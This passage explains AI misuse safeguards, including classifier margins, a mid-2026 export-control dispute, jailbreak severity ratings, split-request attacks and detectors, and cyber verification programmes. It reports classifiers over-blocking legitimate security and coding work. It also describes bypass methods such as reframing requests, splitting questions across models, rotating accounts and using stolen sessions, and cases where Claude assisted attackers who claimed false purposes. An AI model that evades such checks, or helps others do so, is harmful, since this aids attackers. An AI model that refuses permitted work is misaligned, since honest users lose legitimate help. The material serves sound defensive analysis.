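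| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The prohibited tasks help attackers far more than defenders. Defenders regularly perform some of them, for example to check whether an intruder could evade their antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these anyway because they can do great damage and are common in real attacks.

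Blocking the high-risk category is harder to justify, because it includes much of the everyday work of security professionals, such as penetration testing. Anthropic holds that context separates legitimate from harmful work here, but rather than have the classifiers weigh that context, it decided to block this work until it had better controls for limiting access to users it knew it could trust.

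The decision makes sense because a tester's identity and authorisation can't be checked in a conversation, and an intruder could paste in a forged contract. The rule is not absolute, since Anthropic says context can change what the classifiers should block in both dual-use categories.

Searching for flaws falls into two categories, depending on how hard the flaws are to find. If other widely available models could find a flaw, Anthropic sees more benefit than harm in letting Fable 5 find and fix it. A user cannot influence this test by inventing a purpose, but the test is hard to apply because the classifier may have to estimate how difficult it is to find a flaw that nobody has found yet. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

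### How a safety margin weakens a disguise

Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than any earlier model's, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This affects how well faked context works. In the running example, the attached files lowered the probability of misuse from 17% to about 1%, below the 5% threshold.

If the company lowers the threshold to 0.5% to add a safety margin, the attached files are no longer enough. To get the request through, an attacker would need evidence about 40 times as common among honest users as among attackers, up from 3.8 times. But a wide margin protects against faked context largely by excluding context that would otherwise have been good enough, so the classifier also turns away the 599 honest users who attached the same files.

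Another reason Anthropic gives for the margin is that many jailbreaks are narrow, working on requests near the boundary but not on plainly dangerous ones. With a wide margin, most requests near the boundary are harmless, so a jailbreak that gets a few of them through does little damage. This argument assumes that a disguise can lower a request's score by only a limited amount, much like the cap discussed for monotone detectors. The early spam filters had no such limit, so no margin would have protected them against a spammer who kept adding good words.

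Tests before the launch were encouraging. A bug bounty offered outsiders money to report weaknesses, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, which is a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another organisation sent Fable 5 single messages asking for help planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the tester added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

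All the requests in that last test were harmful. A classifier can do well on such requests and still have trouble with ones that attackers and defenders would word the same way.

### What honest users lost

Users were already complaining about false positives in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced new cybersecurity restrictions with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's programming assistant about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer records or shares changes. The system blocked the question and invited him to apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

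According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, users of the programming assistant filed over 30 reports of similar problems that month. The system had blocked prompts in Russian and teaching material for security courses, and it sometimes failed to recognise users whom Anthropic had already approved for security work. Thirty reports are little evidence of how often such errors occurred, but they show that the classifier was reacting to topics and vocabulary that honest people use.

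Security researchers made the same complaint about Fable 5 in June. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reported that even simple tasks such as analysing code triggered the safeguards, and that the researchers blamed keyword filters. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems, not keyword filters, though users blocked by a very cautious classifier may find it hard to tell the difference.

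Anthropic said at launch that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal to release the model sooner. But it also reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback.

That figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about computer security. If 2% of sessions concerned security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, 98% of sessions would still run without a fallback. The classifiers could therefore be a mild inconvenience for the public and a serious obstacle for security professionals. The average also counts fallbacks in biology and chemistry, where Fable 5 initially handed over most requests.

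A later comparison gives a better idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance outside security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference in their scores should come from the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Paddo reads Anthropic's results as showing that the cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

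### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the country from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. Fable 5 had refused when they asked for a security review, but it would identify software flaws if they presented the work as routine maintenance. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that the Trump administration learned of the matter partly through a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House.

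The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get round the safeguards, so could the country's adversaries. This could plausibly cause harm, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker can learn from a repaired file where the original was weak. It was also reasonable to worry that such a simple change had got past the safeguards within days, when the model's public release depended on their being strong.

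Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as narrow and the flaws it had uncovered as minor and already known. The company argued that recalling every model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

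Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert and the founder of Luta Security, to review the Amazon report. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considered this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. She said Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for the government to lift the controls, though Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report.

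Outsiders have had little independent evidence to judge these claims. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report, and the most detailed public accounts of it come from her and Anthropic. Their accounts differ slightly. Moussouris describes scripts for testing repairs, which the researchers produced through several manual steps, while Anthropic mentions a demonstration of an exploit. These could be much the same thing, since a good way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw.

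Anthropic and the government were also partly addressing different questions. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that this finding gave attackers little they did not already have, but the government worried about what else the same approach might get Fable 5 to reveal. Moussouris says that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. If weaker models could find those flaws, the experiment could not show whether Fable 5 would also have revealed a flaw that only it could find.

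The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extremely strong.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. Developers of the PDF detector described earlier had likewise protected it against an attack they expected, but a different attack defeated it. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had wrongly thought that the company could not block the behaviour, but was right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.

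### Faked context or ambiguous intent

The Amazon finding is a weak example of faked context. The researchers described the task differently, and their description was true in a sense, because they asked for repairs and the model made them. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they invented an employer, forged an authorisation or attached misleading files.

In benign-feature injection, somebody may notice that the harmful item doesn't belong with the material around it. The problem here was ambiguous intent, and there was no such mismatch to notice. A maintainer and an attacker could send exactly the same request about the same code, and only what happened to the answer afterwards would distinguish them.

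Yet an attacker had a similar opportunity. The harmless description got the request past the classifier, anyone could write it, and writing it took no effort. Unlike advice on recognising phishing emails, the answer was still useful to an attacker, although Moussouris's account suggests that turning it into working scripts took some work. All four conditions for an exploitable channel can therefore hold even when nobody has lied.

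It may also have been reasonable at first for the classifier to treat the harmless description as evidence of an honest purpose. Programmers ask for repairs all the time, and probably few attackers did so in the first days after the launch. Once the technique was in the news, any attacker could copy it, so the description became weaker evidence. The attached files in the running example lost their value as evidence in the same way.

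A company can expose false context by checking it, for instance by testing whether the attached source code really produces the program. Checking does not help when the context is true but fits both legitimate work and an attack. The company then has to restrict the answer, find out who is asking, or accept that some attackers will get the same help as everyone else.

### Rating how serious a bypass is

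The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The draft adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers can learn of it. If the first score is zero, the rating stops there and the jailbreak counts as informational.

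Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, the first score would be zero or close to it, however easy the technique was to copy. The government might object that such a rating depends heavily on which flaws the researchers happened to try. The draft partly allows for this by letting evaluators raise, but not lower, a rating if they think the formula underestimates the danger. One reason for raising it is that the jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to fix, and Moussouris described this one in similar terms.

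### Looser classifiers from August to November

Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards first. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because well-resourced attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Some legitimate research also looks dangerous. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril started from toxic parts of snake venom.

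Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 7 update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

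The update mostly helped people who wanted to understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results or study biology. Fable 5 still handed off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The new rules therefore sort requests mainly by what they ask for, which is harder to fake than a reason for asking. Someone who disguises a virology question as a question about a blood test is likely to get an answer about blood tests. The approach does little to help professional virologists, whose honest questions may be identical to an attacker's.

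A similar change for cybersecurity followed in September with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, any user may ask it to look for flaws in source code. That appears to cover the plain request for a security review that Fable 5 refused in the Amazon researchers' experiment. When the model may answer such a request, attackers gain nothing by disguising it, and honest users no longer have to prove their honesty. But attackers can make the request too, so the policy makes sense only if finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

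Anthropic widened the safety margin again for Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable, but still reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. The classifier may have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The way Anthropic counts false positives may also contribute, since it includes only uses that the classifier is "not intended to block", which leaves out the harmless requests it blocks on purpose in the margin. The new safeguards were still more likely to interrupt users than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

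Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the biology reduction compounds the one in August, Fable now blocks about a tenth as many biology requests as it did at launch, though Anthropic measured the two changes separately and perhaps on different mixes of users.

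Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the blocks that were removed were mistakes, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They still block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biological research. Organisations that need the model for such work can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic decides whether to grant access based on who they are, before they send a request.

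## Attackers who posed as legitimate users, and detection across many requests

Researchers devised most of the disguises described so far in order to test a classifier. AI companies investigating accounts for suspected misuse have found that real attackers also falsely claim legitimate purposes.

### False purposes in real campaigns

In the best-known case, Anthropic detected a hacking group in September 2025 that it believes worked for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Claude accepted this and did 80%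 to 90% of the hands-on work, though some of the stolen credentials it reported did not work.

The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools for penetration testing, so its requests also resembled an honest tester's. An automated framework split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic eventually noticed the group because its activity was so sustained, then spent ten days tracing and banning its accounts.

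Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives more examples. In one, an operator linked to a technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform and presented it as a tool against disinformation. The platform actually ran about 1,000 fake social media accounts and targeted voters in Malaysia. Claude refused some requests, including one involving a made-up dossier, which it recognised as political defamation. The operator then toned down the wording and kept building the same platform. Anthropic's internal detection systems found the account.

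Another user claimed to be a US defence manufacturer. Anthropic concluded that this person was in China and probably associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. Claude helped write a specification for a torpedo interception system, a proposal of more than 200 pages, and parts of the control software. Anthropic found the case through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development, and does not report any refusals.

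The attackers supplied all three claims as context themselves, and writing them took almost no effort. It is harder to tell how much each claim helped. In the espionage case, Anthropic calls the role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. But the operators also hid the larger attack by dividing it up, and Anthropic does not report how Claude responded without the false claim.

### What the published cases leave out

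These reports include only attackers who were caught, and Anthropic chose the most notable and novel of those. Anthropic also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But its automated safeguards and investigators found those accounts too, so the group would not include an attacker whose story convinced both.

Anthropic acknowledges that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated attackers, and that more skilled ones keep their requests plausible. Some discoveries also depended on outside tips. Anthropic began investigating a political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after one from researchers who track the Wagner Group.

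Only one case in the September report involved Claude Fable or Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Their stronger safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 was also publicly available for only about two of the nine months.

The reports also leave out honest users who make the same claims, and many people who say they are testing a client's security really are. A company therefore cannot calculate the claim's likelihood ratio from the reports, which cover only caught attackers, a biased sample of all attackers. The cases show that attackers invent purposes and that Claude sometimes believes them, but not how often either happens.

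### Why one request may hold too little evidence

An attacker needs no false story for many steps in a harmful project. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The paper also cites a February 2025 OpenAI report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used AI to write cover letters and answer interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

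Anthropic describes an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. Claude was less consistent when the developer divided the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions.

Sometimes even a whole conversation looks innocent. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to these characters during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's standing instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in any one exchange revealed the fraud. The studio was the attacker, so its instructions were context supplied by the attacker.

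A made-up example shows how much a user's history can add. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users is an attacker, and that each request of a certain kind has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One such request raises the probability of misuse from 0.1% to 0.15%, far too little to act on. If the requests were independent evidence, 10 of them would raise it to about 5.5%, just above the 5% threshold used earlier, and 20 would raise it to 77%.

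In practice, a user's requests are not independent. A professional penetration tester sends suspicious-looking requests all day, so a classifier that multiplied the likelihood ratios for each request would soon flag the tester as well. A longer history helps most if it contains something that separates attackers from honest professionals, such as a story that keeps changing.

### A benchmark of split requests

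Brown and colleagues measured how well splitting works and how well detectors catch it. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models gave the same answer, a cautious model refused to answer, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the questions passed, 50 in biology and 15 in cybersecurity.

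In the attack, a weak model without safeguards divides a question into harmless-looking parts and puts each part to a stronger model that has safeguards. The weak model then works out an answer from the replies. Brown and colleagues define the attacker's gain on a set of questions T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of questions the attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model answers correctly alone.

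When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them, so it answered only 1.3% correctly. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6%, while the best of four jailbreaking methods reached 18.7%. Splitting had no such advantage against less cautious models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it reached 82%, and the best jailbreaks reached 89%.

The attacker's gain is smaller than the jump from 1.3% suggests. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing, which gives 25% on questions with four options, so GPT-5's help added roughly 25 percentage points. Attackers with better models of their own may gain less. One open model, Qwen3-235B, answered 73% of the questions correctly on its own and did no better with help from GPT-5. The gains in cybersecurity were also smaller.

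To test detectors, the researchers mixed parts of these questions with parts of similar questions that models answer freely. The table shows each detector's AUC (guessing gives 0.5). Llama Guard is Meta's model for screening prompts.

| Detector | Judging each request alone | Remembering each user's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
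| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Split questions were much harder to recognise than jailbreaks, on which the trained version of Llama Guard scored 0.89. Memory helped the larger model considerably and the smaller one only slightly, probably because the larger model is better at finding a pattern in a long list of requests.

The design of the memory also mattered. The simplest memory keeps only a user's latest requests, so an attacker can defeat it by asking harmless questions until the incriminating ones drop out. This is benign-feature injection with whole requests as padding. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model judge them together. Ordinary questions cannot easily displace these requests, much as harmless features cannot displace the largest values in MalSets. But this method has no guarantee like that of MalSets,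 because a language model makes the final decision.

Even with this memory, only 13% to 19% of the detector's flags were correct when the researchers set it to catch 90% of the harmful cases. The share depended on how many harmless requests the attacker mixed in. (The paper reports the share of flags that were wrong, which it mislabels the false positive rate.) Without memory, 16% of flags were correct when one request in 10 was harmful, and under 1% were correct when one in 400 was.

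A company could therefore use such a detector to choose which accounts to examine more closely, but not to ban people automatically. It might do better on ordinary traffic than in the test, because the test's harmless questions covered the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones. But attackers are probably rarer among real users than in the test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

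### Keeping a false story consistent

An attacker can quickly invent a good reason for one request, but later requests still have to serve the attacker's real project and may contradict that reason.

One user claimed to be an American defence manufacturer but wanted documents in Chinese that would win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer. A Russian procurement manager claimed that a customer needed certain magnetic sensors for civilian biomedical work, but also had Claude write briefings that described the purchasing operation as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic notes that this person's requests for quotations and supplier searches each looked mundane on their own. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation.

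Other attackers were more careful but still needed help with the real task. A group developing guided weapons in Yemen concealed what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Within hours of what appears to have been a failed rocket test, the group returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong.

These contradictions are clear to an investigator in hindsight. Anthropic does not say whether any of them triggered an alarm, so they are weak evidence that an automated detector would have noticed. Honest users can also seem inconsistent, for example if they work for several clients or share an account with colleagues.

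### Fresh accounts, other providers and deleted data

A detector can use a history of requests only if it can tell which requests came from the same user. In the arithmetic above, 20 suspicious requests from one account gave a 77% probability of misuse. If the attacker instead sends two requests from each of 10 accounts, the probability for each account is only about 0.2%.

One person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Brown and colleagues argue that an attacker who keeps opening accounts may need new payment details or identity documents each time, and that the switching itself may look unusual. But a French-speaking hacktivist avoided opening accounts by using stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to Claude, and mixed the harmful requests in with those of the keys' owners.

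Resellers create a different problem because many unrelated people share one account. Anthropic found an account serving more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application to study how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. The account's history would contain little information about that customer, because other customers produced most of it.

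Attackers can also divide their work among AI companies. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the application to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through a service that stored no conversations. It used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

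Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relays, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then expanded the feature that sent biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the feature as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Still, the case shows that a ban may achieve little when users can open new accounts and turn to other models for answers that Claude withholds.

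Stronger safeguards at one company may send attackers to another. Anthropic says staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, expressly because they considered those models less protected. AI companies can partly counter this by sharing what they find, as OpenAI did with its tip about Kenya.

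### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and their privacy cost

Many regulated businesses want zero data retention, under which an AI company analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. This protects confidential material, but it prevents a detector from comparing today's request with last week's. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it therefore began requiring 30 days of storage for organisations that previously had zero data retention. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

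Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses objected to the data retention rule because it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on November 24 that the system had entered public beta.

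Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of the traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any alerts to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

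This arrangement should work best when the customer is honest and somebody else is misusing its account. A customer whose key was stolen knows what its staff are working on, and may quickly recognise requests that don't fit. Anthropic usually lacks that knowledge. The attacker does not control it, so it can serve as verified context.

But the alert goes to the customer, who may be the attacker. A reseller that profits from evading safeguards would have little reason to act on it. The announcement does not explain what happens when a customer ignores an alert, whether Anthropic's systems can compare activity between customers who each hold their own records, or how long the rolling window is. If the window holds only recent requests, an attacker could push older ones out, as in Brown and colleagues' test.

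To smooth the transition, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new safeguards were ready. This preserved those customers' privacy, but Anthropic could not review their past requests in the meantime.

The new system reduces the privacy risk but doesn't eliminate it. As The Stack points out, customers choose where to keep the data, but they must still store it, and Anthropic's systems can monitor it. The records may include privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and they could leak. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so switching to OpenAI may not help a business that objects to the arrangement.

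Customers also pay for the storage and, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, have to find staff to deal with the alerts. Each false alarm may lead a colleague to read an innocent employee's conversations. At the accuracy in Brown and colleagues' test, more than four out of five alerts would be false. Anthropic's detectors may be much more accurate, but its announcement gives no false alarm rate for them.

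## Checking who the user is instead of trusting what they attach

Some requests are ambiguous even when everything in them is true. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The researcher's stated goal was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue covered molecules that cause paralysis as well as ones that relieve pain. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields, and that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users.

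Vetting users gives the company verified context. In the running example, suppose the company ignores the attached files and instead lowers the score for verified accounts. If these accounts send 599 of the 999 honest requests and 6 of the 200 harmful ones, the probability that one of their requests is misuse is about 1%, the same as with the files. That probability stays under the 5% threshold as long as verified accounts send no more than 31 of the harmful requests, so the benefit depends on how hard it is for attackers to get a verified account.

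### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access. In a September 2026 email titled *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, Anthropic told one applicant that it had adjusted its safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers, which cover Claude Mythos and newer Opus and Sonnet models.

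| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

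The tiers allow much of the high-risk work that Fable 5 blocks because its classifiers cannot confirm who is asking. Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access must provide a government photo ID and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs an outside credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for reporting a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A small firm without one can instead provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and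 a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Other requirements make it harder for outsiders to use an approved account. Defense Access requires a second login factor and new API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer allow API keys. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks on staff.

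Anthropic does not verify all of this independently. Its software enforces some settings, such as the limits on API keys, but organisations only attest that they have the required controls. An in-house testing team also attests that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Organisations still supply this context themselves, although a false statement puts their account at risk.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model and review the results before the client receives them. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.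 Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that an attacker with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm, but one who receives only a finished patch or alert has much less opportunity to do so.

The programme normally requires Anthropic to retain users' data to check for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can still use zero data retention. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

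### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began with automated identity checks and later added more tiers. The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August.

Blue reduces refusals of defensive work, such as malware analysis, on some general-purpose models. Red also covers penetration testing and exploit development, and gives organisations access to models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. Only Red reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest general-purpose models. As at Anthropic, individuals can normally apply only for the lower tier.

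Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. Biometric Update reports that the identity check includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. A user who turns off the required account security can lose approval, and turning it back on does not automatically restore access.

The two programmes differ in how they limit approved users. OpenAI leaves the looser safeguards off by default, and users of its newer models have to turn them on before making a request. This keeps routine work under the standard safeguards, though someone who took over an account might also be able to turn on the looser ones. OpenAI bars approved users from extending their access to customers, and refers firms that want to to a separate partner programme. It also handles data retention separately. It accepts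 API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model, only from approved network addresses.

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that the identity and work information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and works in combination with other safeguards.

### What a verified account proves

An identity check shows who held an account at the time of the check, but not why that person sends a particular request or who owns the code in it. Both companies forbid unauthorised testing, but a verified tester could still upload a competitor's program without permission, and the identity check would not reveal this.

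A company can check some kinds of control directly. When applicants use Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic has them run a command that shows they administer the cloud account. But this doesn't show who owns a program they later ask Claude to analyse.

Evidence of past security work has a similar limit. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The criminal claimed to have received bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the companies could have confirmed the payments, and an applicant with this history would have had a genuine record of security work.

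Verification also makes misuse riskier for the person whose name is on the account. Someone banned from an anonymous account can open another, but a verified professional who is banned needs another identity or organisation to regain access, and may face legal action. This should deter some people, but not those who use somebody else's account.

### Stolen, false and resold access

A thief who takes over a verified account also gets its permissions. ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys for AI services during several break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic points out that attackers can resell stolen AI credentials, or use them so that the victim pays for the computing and the attack appears to come from the victim.

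Strong login methods do not prevent every theft. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an investigation for the identity company Okta, explains that malware can copy a session token, the data that keeps someone logged in. A thief who reuses the token does not have to log in. Kirk examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid tokens for technology and AI services.

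In August 2026, Anthropic confirmed that malware was hijacking Claude sessions (Paganini, 2026, *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*). The company signed out the compromised sessions and removed saved payment details, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*. A physical security key protects the login but not a session that malware has already copied. Limiting access to known network addresses helps more, because a stolen session token then fails from any other address. These reports concern AI accounts in general, so they do not show how often thieves obtain verified accounts.

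Attackers can also defeat the identity check. One Russian-speaking criminal set up fake verification sites that relayed everything to the real ones, so victims completed a genuine identity check and the criminal captured the verified session. The same criminal automated fake sign-ups at exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity-verification steps. The criminal also wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, but Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed.

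Insiders can abuse verified access without stealing or forging anything. Anthropic limits the number of users and checks their backgrounds, which reduces this risk, but a background check can't detect a malicious insider with a clean record. One member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic disrupted had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. This shows that attackers can have respectable careers in the field, though it isn't a case of someone abusing verified access.

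Resale is already common for ordinary accounts. Kirk describes Poison Claude, a service with nearly 900 active users that sold cheap access to Claude by collecting $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business. Other sellers offer discounts of 70% to 90%. Verified access would probably sell for more. Both companies prohibit resale, but they can enforce the ban only when they detect it.

These methods usually take more time and money than adding text to a prompt. Anyone who learns that a false claim of authorisation works can copy it for free, while a single ban can make a false identity or a year-old shell company useless. Stolen sessions are cheaper because criminals collect them in bulk, though few are likely to belong to accounts with Red Team Access. Kirk reports that Okta has not seen passkeys, a login method that replaces passwords, in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. This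 may mean that requiring passkeys makes mass registration harder, or only that fraudsters have not needed them yet.

### When honest applicants fail the check

Identity checks can move false positives from the classifier to the application process. A researcher whose application is wrongly rejected still faces the standard safeguards on every request, whereas a mistaken flag interrupts only one.

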